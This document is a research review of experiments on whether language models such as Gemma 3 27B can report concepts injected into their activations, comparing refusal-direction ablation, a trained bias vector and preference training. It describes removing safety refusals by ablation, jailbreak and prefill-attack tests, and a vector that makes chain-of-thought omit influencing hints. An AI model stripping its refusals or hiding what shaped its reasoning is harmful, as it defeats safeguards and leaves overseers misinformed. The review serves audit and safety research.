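The gates in Gemma promote "no" by default and develop in post-training, so they are the most obvious place to look for a learned denial. Ablating the refusal direction does not remove this default "no". In the ablated model, the main gate is still most active when there is no injection and still becomes less active as an injection grows in either direction. Two other gates that the researchers examined behave the same way.

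The evidence that the gating stage survives ablation looks solid, although part of it depends on an imperfect method. The researchers identified the gates with transcoders, which are separately trained approximations of parts of a model, and they applied transcoders trained on the unmodified Gemma to the ablated one. Zou and colleagues object that features found this way may not match the model's own computation. They studied attention heads instead and found sets of 32 heads with a gate-like role in each of three model families. When they reset these heads to their values from a run without an injection, the models reported fewer injections. Another check, in Gemma 3 27B, doesn't need transcoders. In both the unmodified and the ablated model, detection fell most when the researchers replaced the output of one block in layer 45, where the main gate is, with its average output from runs without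 an injection.

A denial could still act somewhere else. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues saw the probability of "yes" collapse in a Qwen model's last few layers, and one could test whether ablation prevents that collapse. The ablated model may also use evidence that the original does not. The Gemma researchers suggest this because some evidence carriers tracked detection less closely after ablation. If they are right, the ablated model would not simply be reporting what the original had detected and withheld, and its answers would be a poorer guide to what the original knows, which is what an auditor wants to find out.

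The geometry of the concept vectors rules out the version of the denial hypothesis in which some concepts are hard to detect because their vectors point partly towards refusal, so that injecting them provokes a denial. The main axis along which the 500 vectors differ is almost the same as the direction that separates easily detected concepts from poorly detected ones (cosine 0.97), and its cosine with the refusal direction is only −0.09. Less than 1 percent of the axis's squared length lies along the refusal direction, so ablation barely changes it. The result doesn't count against a denial that suppresses reports of all concepts alike, because such a denial would not show up in this measurement.

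A different self-report is harder to reconcile with the hypothesis that refusal only hides accurate self-reports. In *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026), Gemma 3 27B claimed answers as its own less often when someone else had begun them. Ablating the refusal direction cut this gap to 2.4 points, compared with an average of 17.6 points after ablating random directions. Under the hypothesis, the gap should not have shrunk.

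Anthropic's refusal-averse Claude variants give mixed evidence too. Lindsey found that the variants of Sonnet 3.5, Haiku 3.5 and Opus 3 detected injections significantly more often than they gave false positives, while some other variants gave many false positives. The production versions of Opus 4 and 4.1 performed best overall, so a model can do comparatively well without having its refusals removed. The variants' training also put less emphasis on honesty, so differences between them and the production models may not be due to refusal.

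These results support a narrower claim than the one the researchers make. Something in the refusal direction suppresses "yes" answers to the detection question, and in Gemma most of the additional "yes" answers that ablation produces are true. It remains uncertain whether the suppression comes from a learned denial of having thoughts.

### Claims that nobody can check

We can tell that 7.3 percent of the ablated model's control answers were wrong only because the experimenter knows which trials contained an injection. Ablation also increases claims that have no such record to check them against. Kim and colleagues ablated the refusal direction in three models with 2 to 9 billion parameters and asked them to rate, from 0 to 10, how much of a mind various things have. The models' average rating of themselves rose from 2.17 to 4.77.

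Ablation also raised the models' ratings of other things. Technological objects went from 1.88 to 3.66 and natural objects from 2.26 to 4.33, while belief in God rose from 4.58 to 4.81 on a six-point scale. Only the rating for humans did not change significantly. Better access to its own states would give a model no reason to attribute more of a mind to machines and natural objects, so this looks like a broad change in what the models are willing to affirm. Ablation moved the models towards the human average on animals but away from it on technology, which people rated 1.86 on average, almost the same as the unmodified models did.

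Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025), in *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, produced an even larger shift by suppressing or amplifying internal features associated with deception and role-play in Llama 3.3 70B. They told the model to keep its attention on its own act of focusing, then changed the features while it answered whether it was subjectively conscious at that moment. The model said it was conscious in 96 percent of 50 trials with the features suppressed, and in 16 percent with them amplified.

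Berg and colleagues found that the model claimed consciousness less often when its role-play features were stronger, the opposite of what one might expect if the claims were role-play. They suggest that the denials may be the performance. They report that the model answered 44 percent of questions about common misconceptions truthfully with the features suppressed, and 20 percent with them amplified. Changing the features had little systematic effect on responses to prompts for violent, sexual and other disfavoured content, which suggests that the intervention was not just weakening refusals.

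The truthfulness result compares suppressing the deception features with amplifying them, so it may show only that amplification makes answers worse. Suppression alone was also not enough to make the model report experience. It never did so after three control prompts that did not ask it to attend to its own focusing, whether Berg and colleagues suppressed or amplified the features.

Nobody knows the right answer to the question about consciousness on any of these trials, so the 96 percent could all be true or all be false. There is no control condition in which "yes" is known to be wrong, so there is no false positive rate to subtract. Berg and colleagues accept that their results do not show that the model is conscious. Their experiment measures how readily a model makes a claim, whereas concept injection can also measure how often the claim is right. An ablated model's success at detecting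 injected words is therefore no reason to believe its claims to have experiences.

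## Training a bias vector in the same model

Ablation made Gemma 3 27B report more injections without any training on correct reports. In a second experiment on the same model, *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* instead trained it on thousands of correct reports, but let the training change only one vector.

### One vector and two sentences

Each layer of a transformer has an attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. The researchers picked a layer, added a vector b of 5,376 numbers to the output of its MLP, and trained only b. Gemma rescales the MLP's output before adding it to the residual stream, so the shift b produces in the stream varies slightly from token to token.

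Training had four steps:

1. The researchers set aside 100 of their 500 concepts for testing and trained on the other 400.
2. For each training concept they ran 10 injection trials and 10 control trials, 8,000 examples in all. They varied the injection layer from 29 to 55 and the strength from 2 to 5.
3. They paired each example with one of two target answers. For an injection, the target was "Yes, I detect an injected thought about the word", followed by the concept. For a control, it was "No, I do not detect an injected thought."
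4. They adjusted b to make the target answers more probable, going through the examples once in batches of eight. That comes to 1,000 small adjustments.

They repeated this at a range of layers to find where a vector helps most.

### Results on new concepts

The vector at layer 29 worked best. On the 100 held-out concepts, it raised the detection rate by 74.7 percentage points, the introspection rate by 54.7 and the forced identification rate by 21.9. The model gave no false positives with the vector at any layer. Vectors at many layers improved detection, but only those in a narrower band improved forced identification, so naming a concept probably depends more on particular later layers.

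Training raised detection by 74.7 percentage points, so the baseline in this test was at most 25.3 percent, and the rate after training was between 74.7 and 100 percent. The paper's usual baseline is higher, at 38.2 percent for unmodified Gemma with injections at layer 37 and strength 4. For this test, the researchers presumably used or averaged over settings at which the unmodified model does worse.

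The absence of false positives is also less impressive than it sounds. The prompt never names a concept, so control trials for held-out and training concepts differ only in the trial number. Training had already included 4,000 such trials with "No" as the answer. The held-out concepts therefore test whether the model can detect and name new injections, but they don't provide a new test of whether it correctly answers "No" when nothing has been injected.

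### How a constant vector can give two answers

The vector b is the same on every trial, yet the model answers "yes" on some trials and "no" on others. In the simplest case, b only moves the threshold for answering "yes". As in the earlier logit examples, the same shift toward "yes" could flip a marginal "no" on injection trials and leave a clear "no" on control trials almost unchanged.

A constant vector can also produce conditional behaviour. *Interim research report mechanisms of awareness* trained a vector in Gemma 3 12B that made the model choose risky options only when the prompt contained a trigger phrase, even though the researchers added the vector whether or not the phrase was there. They suspect that the vector works through attention, in which a token copies information from earlier tokens that match its query. The vector may change the query to match the trigger. When the researchers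 restored the original queries in all the relevant layers, the trigger stopped working. Similarly, b might direct the model's attention to the tokens that carry an injected concept, but nobody has tested this.

The Gemma researchers examined b with two standard tools. The logit lens, which multiplies an internal vector by the model's output matrix to show which words the vector promotes, revealed a general "YES" component that becomes prominent in layers 33 to 36. The other tool, which breaks a vector down into features, linked b mainly to function words and punctuation. The results differ because the features that a vector activates most are not necessarily the ones that most affect the answer.

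The researchers therefore combined the two kinds of measurement. They scored each feature's part in the effect of an injection as

contribution = (change in the feature per unit of injection strength) × (change in the output per unit of the feature)

and added this up as the strength rose from zero to its full value. Without b, the main gate in layer 45, which promotes "no" by default, is one of the largest contributors. With b, its contribution shrinks and features in layers 58 to 61 take over, including some that played no visible part before. All 28 concepts that the researchers tested showed this pattern.

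For "bread", the researchers could trace the signal from a feature for food preferences at the injection layer, through features for conditional clauses and for the boundaries between questions and answers, to a layer-60 feature that is active just before affirmative replies.

The researchers conclude that b mostly amplifies mechanisms the model already had, because b still helps when the concept is injected after layer 29, and broadly the same injection layers work best with b as without it. In those later injections, b enters the stream before the concept does, so it must work by changing how later layers respond to the injection.

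This conclusion seems to conflict with the feature analysis, in which the signal largely bypasses the main gate. They could both be true if b suppresses the gate all the time, so that an injection no longer needs to. But then something else must keep the model answering "no" on control trials, and the researchers don't identify it. Training on 4,000 control examples may have strengthened another source of "no" answers.

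### Elicitation or a learned answer

The case for elicitation is fairly strong. A vector of 5,376 numbers cannot store 100 words that were absent from its training, so the model must get them from the injected activations. Since b is nearly constant, most of the difference between injection and control trials must also come from the model's own response to the injection.

Some of the gain could still come from learning how to answer. Unmodified Gemma tends to ramble when it detects something, and it described one injection as like "an epic poem dedicated to chocolate". The grader rejects incoherent answers, and a short stock sentence is more likely to be coherent. The forced identification test begins the model's answer with nearly the same words as the training target, so practice at completing that sentence should help there too. The researchers think b mainly produces a more assertive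 style of reporting. It makes answers to introspection questions much shorter but hardly changes the length of answers to everyday or reasoning questions. They also found that the benefit did not extend to other kinds of self-knowledge, and they attribute some of the side effects to the short target sentences.

However, unmodified Gemma detected fewer injections when the prompt required a fixed "Detection: Yes/No" layout. If training on the two sentences helps, it must therefore do more than impose a layout.

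Singh and colleagues object more broadly that such training may give a model a task-specific mechanism instead of revealing a general capacity. They therefore tested only models that had not been trained to detect injections.

The most direct control would be to train b on the same sentences but assign them to trials at random. If the gain remained, it could not depend on what the model had learned about injections. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, used this control in a different yes/no task. They asked models whether a tool would help in a situation, such as a humidifier in a very dry room. They measured discrimination, which they call sensitivity, separately from readiness to say "yes".

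Dong and colleagues' results resemble the contrast between ablation and the bias vector. When they trained four models to imitate copies of themselves steered along a single direction, the models said "yes" more readily, with no significant change in sensitivity. When they trained the same four on correct answers, sensitivity rose in every model and accuracy improved by 17 to 24 points. Training on shuffled answers lowered accuracy. These results make it plausible that the bias vector improved discrimination and did not just lower a threshold, although Dong and colleagues trained LoRA adapters, which have far more capacity than one vector. The improvement in sensitivity did not extend to other benchmarks, where training on shuffled answers produced changes of similar size.

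Another way to check for a learned answer is to test the model on a task it never practised. Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026), in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, trained small Llama models to say which of ten sentences contained an injected concept, then asked them which of two sentences had the stronger injection. The 1-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the trained task rose from 9.6 to 60.6 percent, averaged over layers and strengths. It reached only 14.9 percent when trained on injections of random noise with the same answer format, so the format explains little of the gain.

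The transfer to the second task is less convincing. Guessing gives 50 percent, and the best version of the 1-billion-parameter model rose from 30.2 to only 52.2 percent on average, while the 3- and 8-billion-parameter models stayed below 50. But at the best layer and strength, the 1-billion-parameter model went from 49.9 to 100 percent, so it had learned something usable beyond the trained task.

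Several tests that already exist would suit b:

- Reverse the question. *Introspection or entropy?* asked unmodified models whether a trial was a control trial, so that the right answer after an injection was "no". A general push towards "yes" would make b do worse here. The check matters because, when Dong and colleagues reversed their own wording, most of the shift from imitation training turned out to be a preference for the word "yes".
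- Name a concept and ask whether it is the injected one. In the same replication, none of the 14 models leaned significantly further towards "yes" when the named concept was the right one. A model with b should, if its "yes" depends on the content of the injection.
- Use positions instead of words. In the ten-position task, Zou and colleagues read the answer from the first output token, so practice with a stock sentence should not help. Formats matter even in this task: shuffling the digit labels cut Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 72 to 36 percent.
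- Stop the injection before asking, as Pearson-Vogel and colleagues did, so that it can't push the model towards the concept's name. When their model chose among nine concepts, its answers carried 0.62 bits of information about the right one, and 1.05 bits with a more informative prompt. The maximum is 3.17. Training should at least beat that prompt.

### Comparing the two gains

| | Ablation | Bias vector |
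|---|---|---|
| Gain in detection rate (points) | 53.0 | 74.7 |
| Gain in introspection rate (points) | 19.5 | 54.7 |
| False positive rate afterwards (%) | 7.3 | 0 |
| Concepts in the test | 500 | 100 held out |
| Correct reports used in training | None | 8,000 |

The bias vector does better than ablation on all three measures, most clearly on naming. Its gain in introspection is 73 percent as large as its gain in detection, compared with 37 percent for ablation. But the two experiments differ in ways that favour the vector.

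The ablation figures come from injections at strength 2, while the researchers trained the vector on strengths from 2 to 5. Stronger injections are easier to name, so they may account for some of the vector's lead in naming. The baselines may also differ, since we know only that the vector's baseline was no higher than 25.3 percent.

The larger difference is that the researchers trained the vector on the same task they used to test it. They trained the model to say "yes" and name the concept after an injection, and to say "no" otherwise, which are the three behaviours measured in the table. The researchers also tuned the ablation, but they scored the model on harmful compliance and coherence, not on accurate self-reports. They divided Gemma's 62 layers into 14 regions and ran 500 trials to find how strongly to remove the refusal direction in each.

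A fair comparison would use the same concepts, layers and strengths for both methods, and measure detection at equal false positive rates. It would still compare an untrained model with a trained one. The ablation result is therefore better evidence of what the model could already do than the vector's result, which better shows how well the model can do with very little training.

### A lower threshold or better discrimination

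Two calculations help to interpret these gains. Neither is in the paper, and both use only its published rates.

The first extends the earlier signal-detection analysis of ablation, which assumes that a change in willingness to say "yes" moves the criterion, c, but not discrimination, d′. *Represented but misread* (2026) tested this assumption for language models' judgments and found that it held approximately.

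The values before ablation depend on the unmodified model's false positive rate, which is known only to be close to zero. The table shows how much the values change with that rate.

| Assumed false positive rate before ablation | d′ before | d′ after | c before | c after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.09 | 1.81 | 1.78 | 0.55 |
| 0.1% | 1.85 | 1.81 | 2.16 | 0.55 |
| 0.01% | 2.48 | 1.81 | 2.48 | 0.55 |

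The threshold for "yes" fell in every row, but discrimination improved only in rows where the original rate was above about 0.12 percent, the break-even point found earlier.

The usual correction for a rate of zero adds half a "yes" to the count and one to the number of trials, so the result depends on how many trials were run. With 100 control trials, d′ before ablation would be 1.34 and ablation would seem to help, while with 1,000 it would be 2.05 and ablation would seem to hurt, even though the model had behaved identically. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) had a similar problem. Every model scored 100 percent on one type of item, so the corrected hit rate was the same for all of them and differences in d′ reflected only their false alarms.

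The break-even point also depends on the theory's assumption of a bell curve. If ablation instead added a constant to the logit gap on every trial, and all trials of the same type had the same gap, it would multiply the odds of "yes" by a fixed factor. A factor of 14.6 raises a rate of 10.8 percent to 63.8 percent and a rate of 0.54 percent to 7.3 percent. Under these assumptions, a pure threshold shift would require an original false positive rate of 0.54 percent, compared with 0.12 percent under the bell curve. About 550 control trials without a false positive would rule out a rate that high.

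The same reasoning makes a pure threshold shift harder to believe for the bias vector. A gain of 74.7 points is a move of at least 2.29 on the z scale, compared with 1.59 for ablation, and the false positives did not visibly rise. If the trained model's true false positive rate was 1 percent, a pure threshold shift would require an original rate of about 1 in 500,000 under the bell curve, or about 1 in 5,000 under the constant logit shift. Language models can be that sure of an answer, so a threshold shift is still possible. But the training used labelled examples of both kinds, so a simpler explanation is that the model became better at separating them, at least on this prompt. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* describes the vector as lowering the threshold for accurate self-report, but that is probably only part of what it does.

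### When injections are rare

If injections were rare, most of the ablated model's "yes" answers would be false. In 10,000 trials with 100 injections, the model would correctly report about 64 of the injections. It would also say "yes" on 7.3 percent of the other 9,900 trials, which is about 723 false reports. Only about 8 percent of its 787 "yes" answers would be right.

The unmodified model would detect about 11 of the 100 injections. If its false positive rate were 0.12 percent, it would also give about 12 false reports, so nearly half of its "yes" answers would be right. Ablation would detect six times as many injections, but the auditor would have about 35 times as many reports to check.

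These figures assume that the model answers as it did when the prompt told it to expect an injection on half of the trials. Telling it that injections are rare might make it more cautious. In *Represented but misread*, stating a base rate moved models' thresholds, but unreliably. Base models moved much less than the benchmark, while post-trained versions of Gemma 3 4B and OLMo 2 moved more than the benchmark, by amounts that depended on the wording.

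For the bias vector, the answer depends on how many control trials were run to get the false-positive rate of zero. If n independent control trials produce no false positives, the true false-positive rate is below about 3/n with 95 percent confidence. The last column below assumes a detection rate of 74.7 percent, the lowest rate consistent with the reported gain.

| Control trials, all answered "no" | Upper limit on false positive rate | Lowest share of "yes" answers that are right, with 1 injection in 100 trials |
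|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 20% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 43% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 72% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 88% |

An auditor who wanted nine in ten "yes" answers to be right would need a false positive rate below about 0.08 percent, and roughly 3,600 control trials to establish it. If the model is open, it takes less work to read the probability of "yes" directly from the logits on each control prompt, as Pearson-Vogel and colleagues did with their model.

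Neither method covers untested prompts. The unmodified model's 0 percent false positive rate comes from prompts numbered "Trial 1" to "Trial 10". The researchers found that some higher numbers reliably cause false reports, and that "Trial 30" makes Gemma say it detects apples. More samples from the same ten prompts would not have revealed this, so control trials for the bias vector need to vary both the trial number and the wording.

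## Side effects of ablation and of the bias vector

The bias vector improved detection more than ablation did and seems to leave refusals almost intact, but it makes Gemma worse at two other kinds of honest report. Ablation removes refusals by design, but also changes a model's answers on subjects unrelated to harm.

### Four tests of the bias vector

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reports four tests of Gemma 3 27B with and without the bias vector at layer 29. None of the tests involves injected concepts.

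| Measure | Without the vector (%) | With the vector (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak prompts: full compliance | 40.2 | 42.6 |
| Jailbreak prompts: refusal | 10.0 | 9.4 |
| Spotting made-up content: dialogue | 73.9 | 74.7 |
| Spotting made-up content: question answering | 49.0 | 49.0 |
| Spotting made-up content: summaries | 70.9 | 67.9 |
| Mentioning a hint that changed the answer: MMLU | 37.5 | 21.5 |
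| Mentioning a hint that changed the answer: GPQA | 44.6 | 19.4 |
| Recognising text that someone else put in its answer | 36.3 | 16.1 |
| Wrongly disowning text that it wrote itself | 5.6 | 3.1 |

The jailbreak prompts are a sample of 500 from JailbreakHub, a collection of prompts that people wrote to get around models' safety training. With the bias vector, full compliance rose by 2.4 percentage points and refusals fell by 0.6 points, or three prompts. Differences this small could easily be due to chance, but if we treat the two runs as independent samples, the data are also compatible with a true rise in full compliance of about 8 points.

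This test could detect only a small loss of refusals, because unmodified Gemma refused just 50 of the 500 prompts and complied at least partly with 89.2 percent. The researchers report that the model consistently refused plain harmful requests with and without the vector, but they give no refusal rate.

The second test uses HaluEval, a benchmark in which the model judges whether text contains made-up content, with 10,000 examples for each of the three tasks. On question answering, Gemma did no better than guessing even without the vector, so that result couldn't have shown much harm. The researchers call the changes on all three tasks negligible. The 3-point fall on summaries is small, but with 10,000 examples it is well beyond chance.

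The third test measured how often a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, mentions a hint that changed its answer. The researchers added hints to questions from MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. With the vector, the model mentioned such hints 16 points less often on MMLU and 25 points less often on GPQA. Someone reading the reasoning to find out what influenced an answer would therefore miss the hint more often. The vector may also change which answers a hint can alter, so the model may not have been scored on the same questions with and without it.

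In the fourth test, the researchers sometimes wrote part of the model's answer themselves (prefilling) and tested whether the model could distinguish this text from its own. They used 1,900 examples in 19 categories. With the vector, the share of prefilled answers that the model recognised fell from 36.3 to 16.1 percent. The vector also made the model slightly less likely to deny writing its own text.

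The researchers think the model with the vector is more likely to claim any text as its own, which would produce both changes. The signal-detection measures used earlier suggest that it also became worse at telling prefills from its own answers. If we count a recognised prefill as a hit and one of the model's own answers that it disowns as a false alarm, sensitivity (d′) falls from 1.24 to 0.88. The criterion (c) rises from 0.97 to 1.43, which means the model needs more evidence before it disowns a text.

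This loss matters because the vector is meant to help the model report on itself, and recognising a prefilled answer is a form of self-report, which Lindsey studied alongside concept injection. Training the model to report one kind of interference made it worse at reporting another.

### Did short training answers cause the harm?

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* attributes the losses to the training targets, which were two short, confident sentences. On this account, the vector gave the model a short, assertive style, which hurts performance on tasks that need extended reasoning or careful self-assessment.

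Answer lengths support this. With the vector, the average answer length in the hint test fell from 1,288 to 613 on MMLU and from 2,161 to 1,124 on GPQA. In the prefill test, the model's own texts became 53 percent shorter and its replies about prefilled texts 61 percent shorter.

A rough calculation, which is not in the paper, shows how much of the hint result shorter reasoning could explain. Suppose that every stretch of reasoning of a given length has the same chance of mentioning the hint. If the model mentions the hint in a share p of cases, then shortening the reasoning to a fraction f of its length changes that share to

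1 − (1 − p)^f

For MMLU, p is 0.375 and f is 613/1,288, or about 0.48, so the formula gives 20 percent. The measured figure was 21.5 percent, so shorter reasoning could account for the whole fall. For GPQA, the formula gives 26 percent and the measured figure was 19.4 percent, so shorter reasoning could account for about 18 of the 25 points. The model need not have become more inclined to hide the hint, but its reasoning is less informative to an overseer either way.

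The vector halved the length of answers to exam questions, so the short style also seems to spread further than the vector's small effect on everyday and reasoning prompts suggested.

Nobody has tested the explanation directly. One could train a second vector on longer target answers, in which the model weighs the evidence before giving a verdict, and repeat the hint and prefill tests. If the losses disappeared, the original target sentences would be the cause. If the losses remained, a likelier cause would be the general "YES" component that the researchers found in the vector, since a model that tends to affirm things might also affirm that it wrote a text.

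The researchers suggest that a broader gain in self-knowledge would need a more expressive adapter or training on a wider range of tasks. However, a larger adapter could weaken refusals, as other researchers found when they trained one to detect steering.

### What ablation costs

The direct effect of ablation is that the model refuses less often, and the Gemma researchers tuned the ablation to achieve this. They released the resulting model but don't report how often it refuses the JailbreakHub prompts.

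*Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* ablated the refusal direction in seven open models and compared their answers to 1,085 harmful prompts before and after. The share of harmful answers rose in every model, with increases ranging from 10.6 percentage points in Gemma 3 12B to 70.3 in Qwen3-4B. The rise in Gemma 3 12B was probably small because the chosen direction was poor. The search found no direction that removed refusals without also disturbing harmless behaviour.

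The effect on general ability varies. In the same experiments, accuracy on MMLU changed by at most 2.1 points in the six models tested, and in Gemma 3 27B it fell from 76.4 to 76.2 percent. Kim and colleagues found no significant change on MMLU or on two tests of reasoning about other people's beliefs. But *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (2026) reports that an ablated model's scores on general tasks fell by an average of 12.3 percent.

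Like the bias vector, ablation narrows the gap between how often Gemma 3 27B claims its own answers and how often it claims prefilled ones. On the same scale, the bias vector reduced the gap from 30.7 to 13.0 points and ablation reduced it from 13.1 to 2.4, though the two experiments used different prompts and questions.

The bias vector made the model claim to have written more of both its own answers and the prefilled ones. Ablation made it claim fewer of its own answers (42.6 percent, down from 48.5) and more of the prefilled ones (40.2 percent, up from 35.4), so its reply depended very little on who had written the text.

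### Decisions with nothing to refuse

Refusal benchmarks and exams can both miss changes in how a model judges ordinary situations. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026) looks for such changes in a task that gives a model no reason to refuse. "Abliteration" is a common name for removing the refusal direction from a model's weights.

Fafuła compared the official versions of two open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 30B, with ablated versions published by a single developer. Each model played the research director of an investment fund. It read a fixed set of analysts' notes and a debate about one stock, then decided whether to bet on the price going up or down. It also stated its confidence and wrote one sentence arguing against its decision.

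The design covered 60 stocks on the Warsaw exchange over 18 weeks, with five samples for each stock and week, giving 5,400 decisions per version and 21,600 in all. Weekly stock movements are close to a coin flip, so a consistent difference between two versions reflects an inclination rather than skill. The official versions refused none of their 10,800 decisions.

The table gives the ablated version's average minus the official version's. The last three rows describe the sentence in which the model criticised its own decision.

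| Measure | Gemma 4 26B | Qwen3 30B |
|---|---|---|
| Bets that the price will rise (points) | +12.2 | +7.4 |
| Stated confidence (scale of 0 to 1) | −0.008 | +0.109 |
| Length (words) | +4.0 | +7.4 |
| Words of uncertainty per 100 words | −0.95 | −2.17 |
| Words such as "although" per 100 words | +1.39 | +1.00 |

All of these differences are statistically distinguishable from zero. The shift towards optimism is the best supported, because Fafuła registered the prediction before collecting the data. Both versions read the same evidence, and the gap was also present in weeks when the market fell, at 9.0 points for Gemma and 10.3 for Qwen, so a rising market doesn't explain it.

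The findings about wording are more tentative, because Fafuła finalised the list of uncertainty words only after collecting the data. A registered prediction that ablation would reduce the number of low-confidence answers also failed, because hardly any version gave answers below the chosen threshold.

The confidence result matters most for self-reports because, in this task, ablation changed the models' stated confidence without a matching change in their behaviour. Stated confidence fell slightly in Gemma and rose considerably in Qwen, but decisions stayed about as consistent as before, with 91 to 95 percent of repeated decisions agreeing in all four versions. Neither ablated version predicted the market better than chance, so Qwen's performance did not justify its extra confidence.

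As Fafuła acknowledges, the optimism could also be part of a wider positive or agreeable tendency. Such a tendency might explain some of the ablated Gemma's extra "yes" answers. Questions outside finance, including some where "no" is the agreeable answer, would help separate optimism from agreeableness.

More fundamentally, the study did not include a version with a random direction removed, so we can't tell whether the shifts come from losing the refusal direction or from any edit of that size. This is a concern for Qwen models because, in the prefill experiments, removing random directions from Qwen3-14B changed its recognition gap from 41.8 to −3.1 points, about as much as removing the refusal direction did. The developer has also not fully published its procedure, and the study used only one task and one language, Polish.

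Fafuła found another hazard in using downloaded ablated models. The ablated Gemma came with an outdated prompt template, which garbled the instructions in the first run, so Fafuła discarded that run and repeated it with the official template. An earlier pilot had compared versions compressed in different ways, and the clean comparison overturned its main finding.

Kim and colleagues found that ablation also moved models' survey answers closer to those of human respondents overall. They gave three ablated models 95 questions on religion, values, feelings, hope and freedom from a large American social survey. When asked whether there is life after death, for example, the models' average answer moved from −0.73 to −0.07, on a scale from −1 (a firm "no") to +1 (a firm "yes"). The human average was +0.61.

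Kim and colleagues see this shift in opinions as the recovery of common human views that safety training had suppressed, so they would not call it damage. It is still a problem for an auditor, because a copy whose opinions have shifted may also describe itself differently for reasons unrelated to better access to its own states.

### The safety comparison so far

No study appears to have run the same side-effect tests on the ablated Gemma and the Gemma with the bias vector. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* compares the bias vector only with the unmodified model. *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* comes closest. It tested both ablation and trained adapters on Gemma 3 27B, but not a bias vector. Its adapters improved recognition of prefilled text but raised the success rate of prefill attacks from 39.6 percent to between 66 and 68 percent.

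The claim that the bias vector is safer than ablation is true partly by construction. The researchers chose the ablation settings for producing harmful compliance, but trained the vector on examples about injected thoughts, so there was no direct reason for it to affect refusals. The comparison also leaves out possible harms from the bias vector. The vector makes Gemma's reasoning less open about hints, but nobody has published the same test for the ablated model, which might do better or worse.

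Adding a vector isn't inherently safe either. *Steering Externalities* (Xiong, He and colleagues, 2026) found that steering a model for a harmless purpose can weaken its refusals.

A fairer comparison would vary the strength of both interventions and measure the detection, false positive and refusal rates at each strength on the same prompts. This would show how many refusals each method removes for a given gain in detection. The results on five models suggest that ablation may not need to remove every refusal. In those tests, the researchers used the weakest ablation they tried that bypassed refusals on at least three of ten harmful prompts, and Gemma's peak gain was still 58.2 points. But they don't report how many refusals remained at that strength, and ten prompts would give only a crude estimate.

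If the model stops refusing requests, that matters little in an auditor's private copy. Poorer recognition of prefilled text matters more, because it affects the answers the auditor is collecting.

### Recommended audits

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* recommends checking refusal rates on harmful instructions and asking about unusual claims in prompts that tempt a model to make things up. The four tests of the bias vector only partly cover these two checks. The jailbreak test is a version of the first, although the model would refuse plain harmful requests more often to begin with, which would leave more room for the refusal rate to fall. None of the tests covers unusual claims. HaluEval measures whether the model can spot invented content in a text it is given, not whether it invents things itself when asked a leading question. Lederman and Mahowald's question about Donald Trump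 injecting thoughts into a cow is closer to the second check, because the experimenter knows that "yes" is wrong.

Neither check would have caught the drop in mentions of hints or the shift in investment decisions. An audit should therefore also cover the model's written reasoning, its other self-reports and some ordinary judgments. Xiong and colleagues advise developers to test a steered model with and without the steering before release, and to repeat the tests whenever the vector, layers or strength changes.

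The Gemma researchers also want the phenomenon replicated in other model families and at other stages of training before anyone treats it as general. In safety-critical settings, they recommend using a model's report of a detection only as an auxiliary signal.

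## Preference training against denials of internal states

In a third experiment, *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* tested whether learned denials of internal states suppress true reports, by training models against the denials and then repeating the injection trials. The other two methods don't test this directly, because ablation removes a direction tied to refusing harmful requests and the bias vector is trained on correct reports of injections.

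### Five sets of answer pairs

The researchers used DPO to train LoRA adapters for the five models they had ablated: Gemma 3 27B, Qwen2.5-14B, Yi-1.5-9B, Ministral-8B and OLMo 3.1 32B. They started from the finished chat models, not from the earlier versions they had used to find the stage at which detection emerges. They trained each rank-32 adapter for two passes over about 1,000 answer pairs. They tuned the injection layer and one DPO setting for each model, but adapters for the same model differed only in the content of their training pairs.

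GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote four of the five datasets from about 30 hand-written topics. The fifth is a random sample of OLMo's public preference data. The table gives invented examples that match the paper's descriptions.

| Dataset | Question | Preferred answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal states | Do you enjoy music? | Yes, I feel real pleasure when I think about it. | As a language model, I don't have feelings. |
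| Functional counterpart | Do you enjoy music? | Not as people do, but something in me works in a similar way. | Unlike humans, I can't enjoy anything. |
| Emotive voice | How do rainbows form? | Oh, I love this one! Raindrops bend the sunlight. | Raindrops bend the sunlight. |
| Hedging | Do you enjoy music? | Perhaps I do, but I'm not sure. | Yes, I do. (Or, in other pairs: No, I don't.) |
| Random pairs | Summarise this email. | An accurate summary | A summary that omits the deadline |

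The last three datasets are controls. One tests whether an emotional style is enough to raise detection, since unmodified Gemma's successful reports are often gushing ("Oh... oh wow"). The hedging dataset tests whether sounding less certain is enough. Its rejected answers include firm affirmations as well as firm denials, because rejecting only denials would also train the model against denial. The random pairs test whether further preference training of any kind helps.

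DPO lowers the following loss for each pair:

loss = −log σ(β(p − q))

Here p is the change in the log-probability of the preferred answer since training began, and q is the change for the rejected answer. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the gap between p and q affects the loss. At the start p and q are both 0, so the loss is 0.69. With β at 0.1, raising p to 2 and lowering q to −3 reduces the loss to 0.47. Raising both to 2 leaves it at 0.69, so the training does not reward anything that the two answers have in common. In the functional-counterpart pairs, for example, both answers say that the model differs from humans, so DPO rewards only the claim that something in the model plays the same role.

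### Only the affirming pairs helped reliably

At injection strength 2, training on functional counterparts increased detection minus false positives in all five models, and training on internal states did so in all but Ministral-8B. In both cases, detection rose while false positives stayed near zero. The gains were largest in Gemma and Qwen and smallest in OLMo. The paper plots these gains but doesn't tabulate them, so they are hard to compare with the 53 points from ablation.

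Gemma also gained the most from ablation, and OLMo the least, as we would expect if both interventions release the same suppressed reports. But OLMo may detect few injections, which would leave either method few reports to release.

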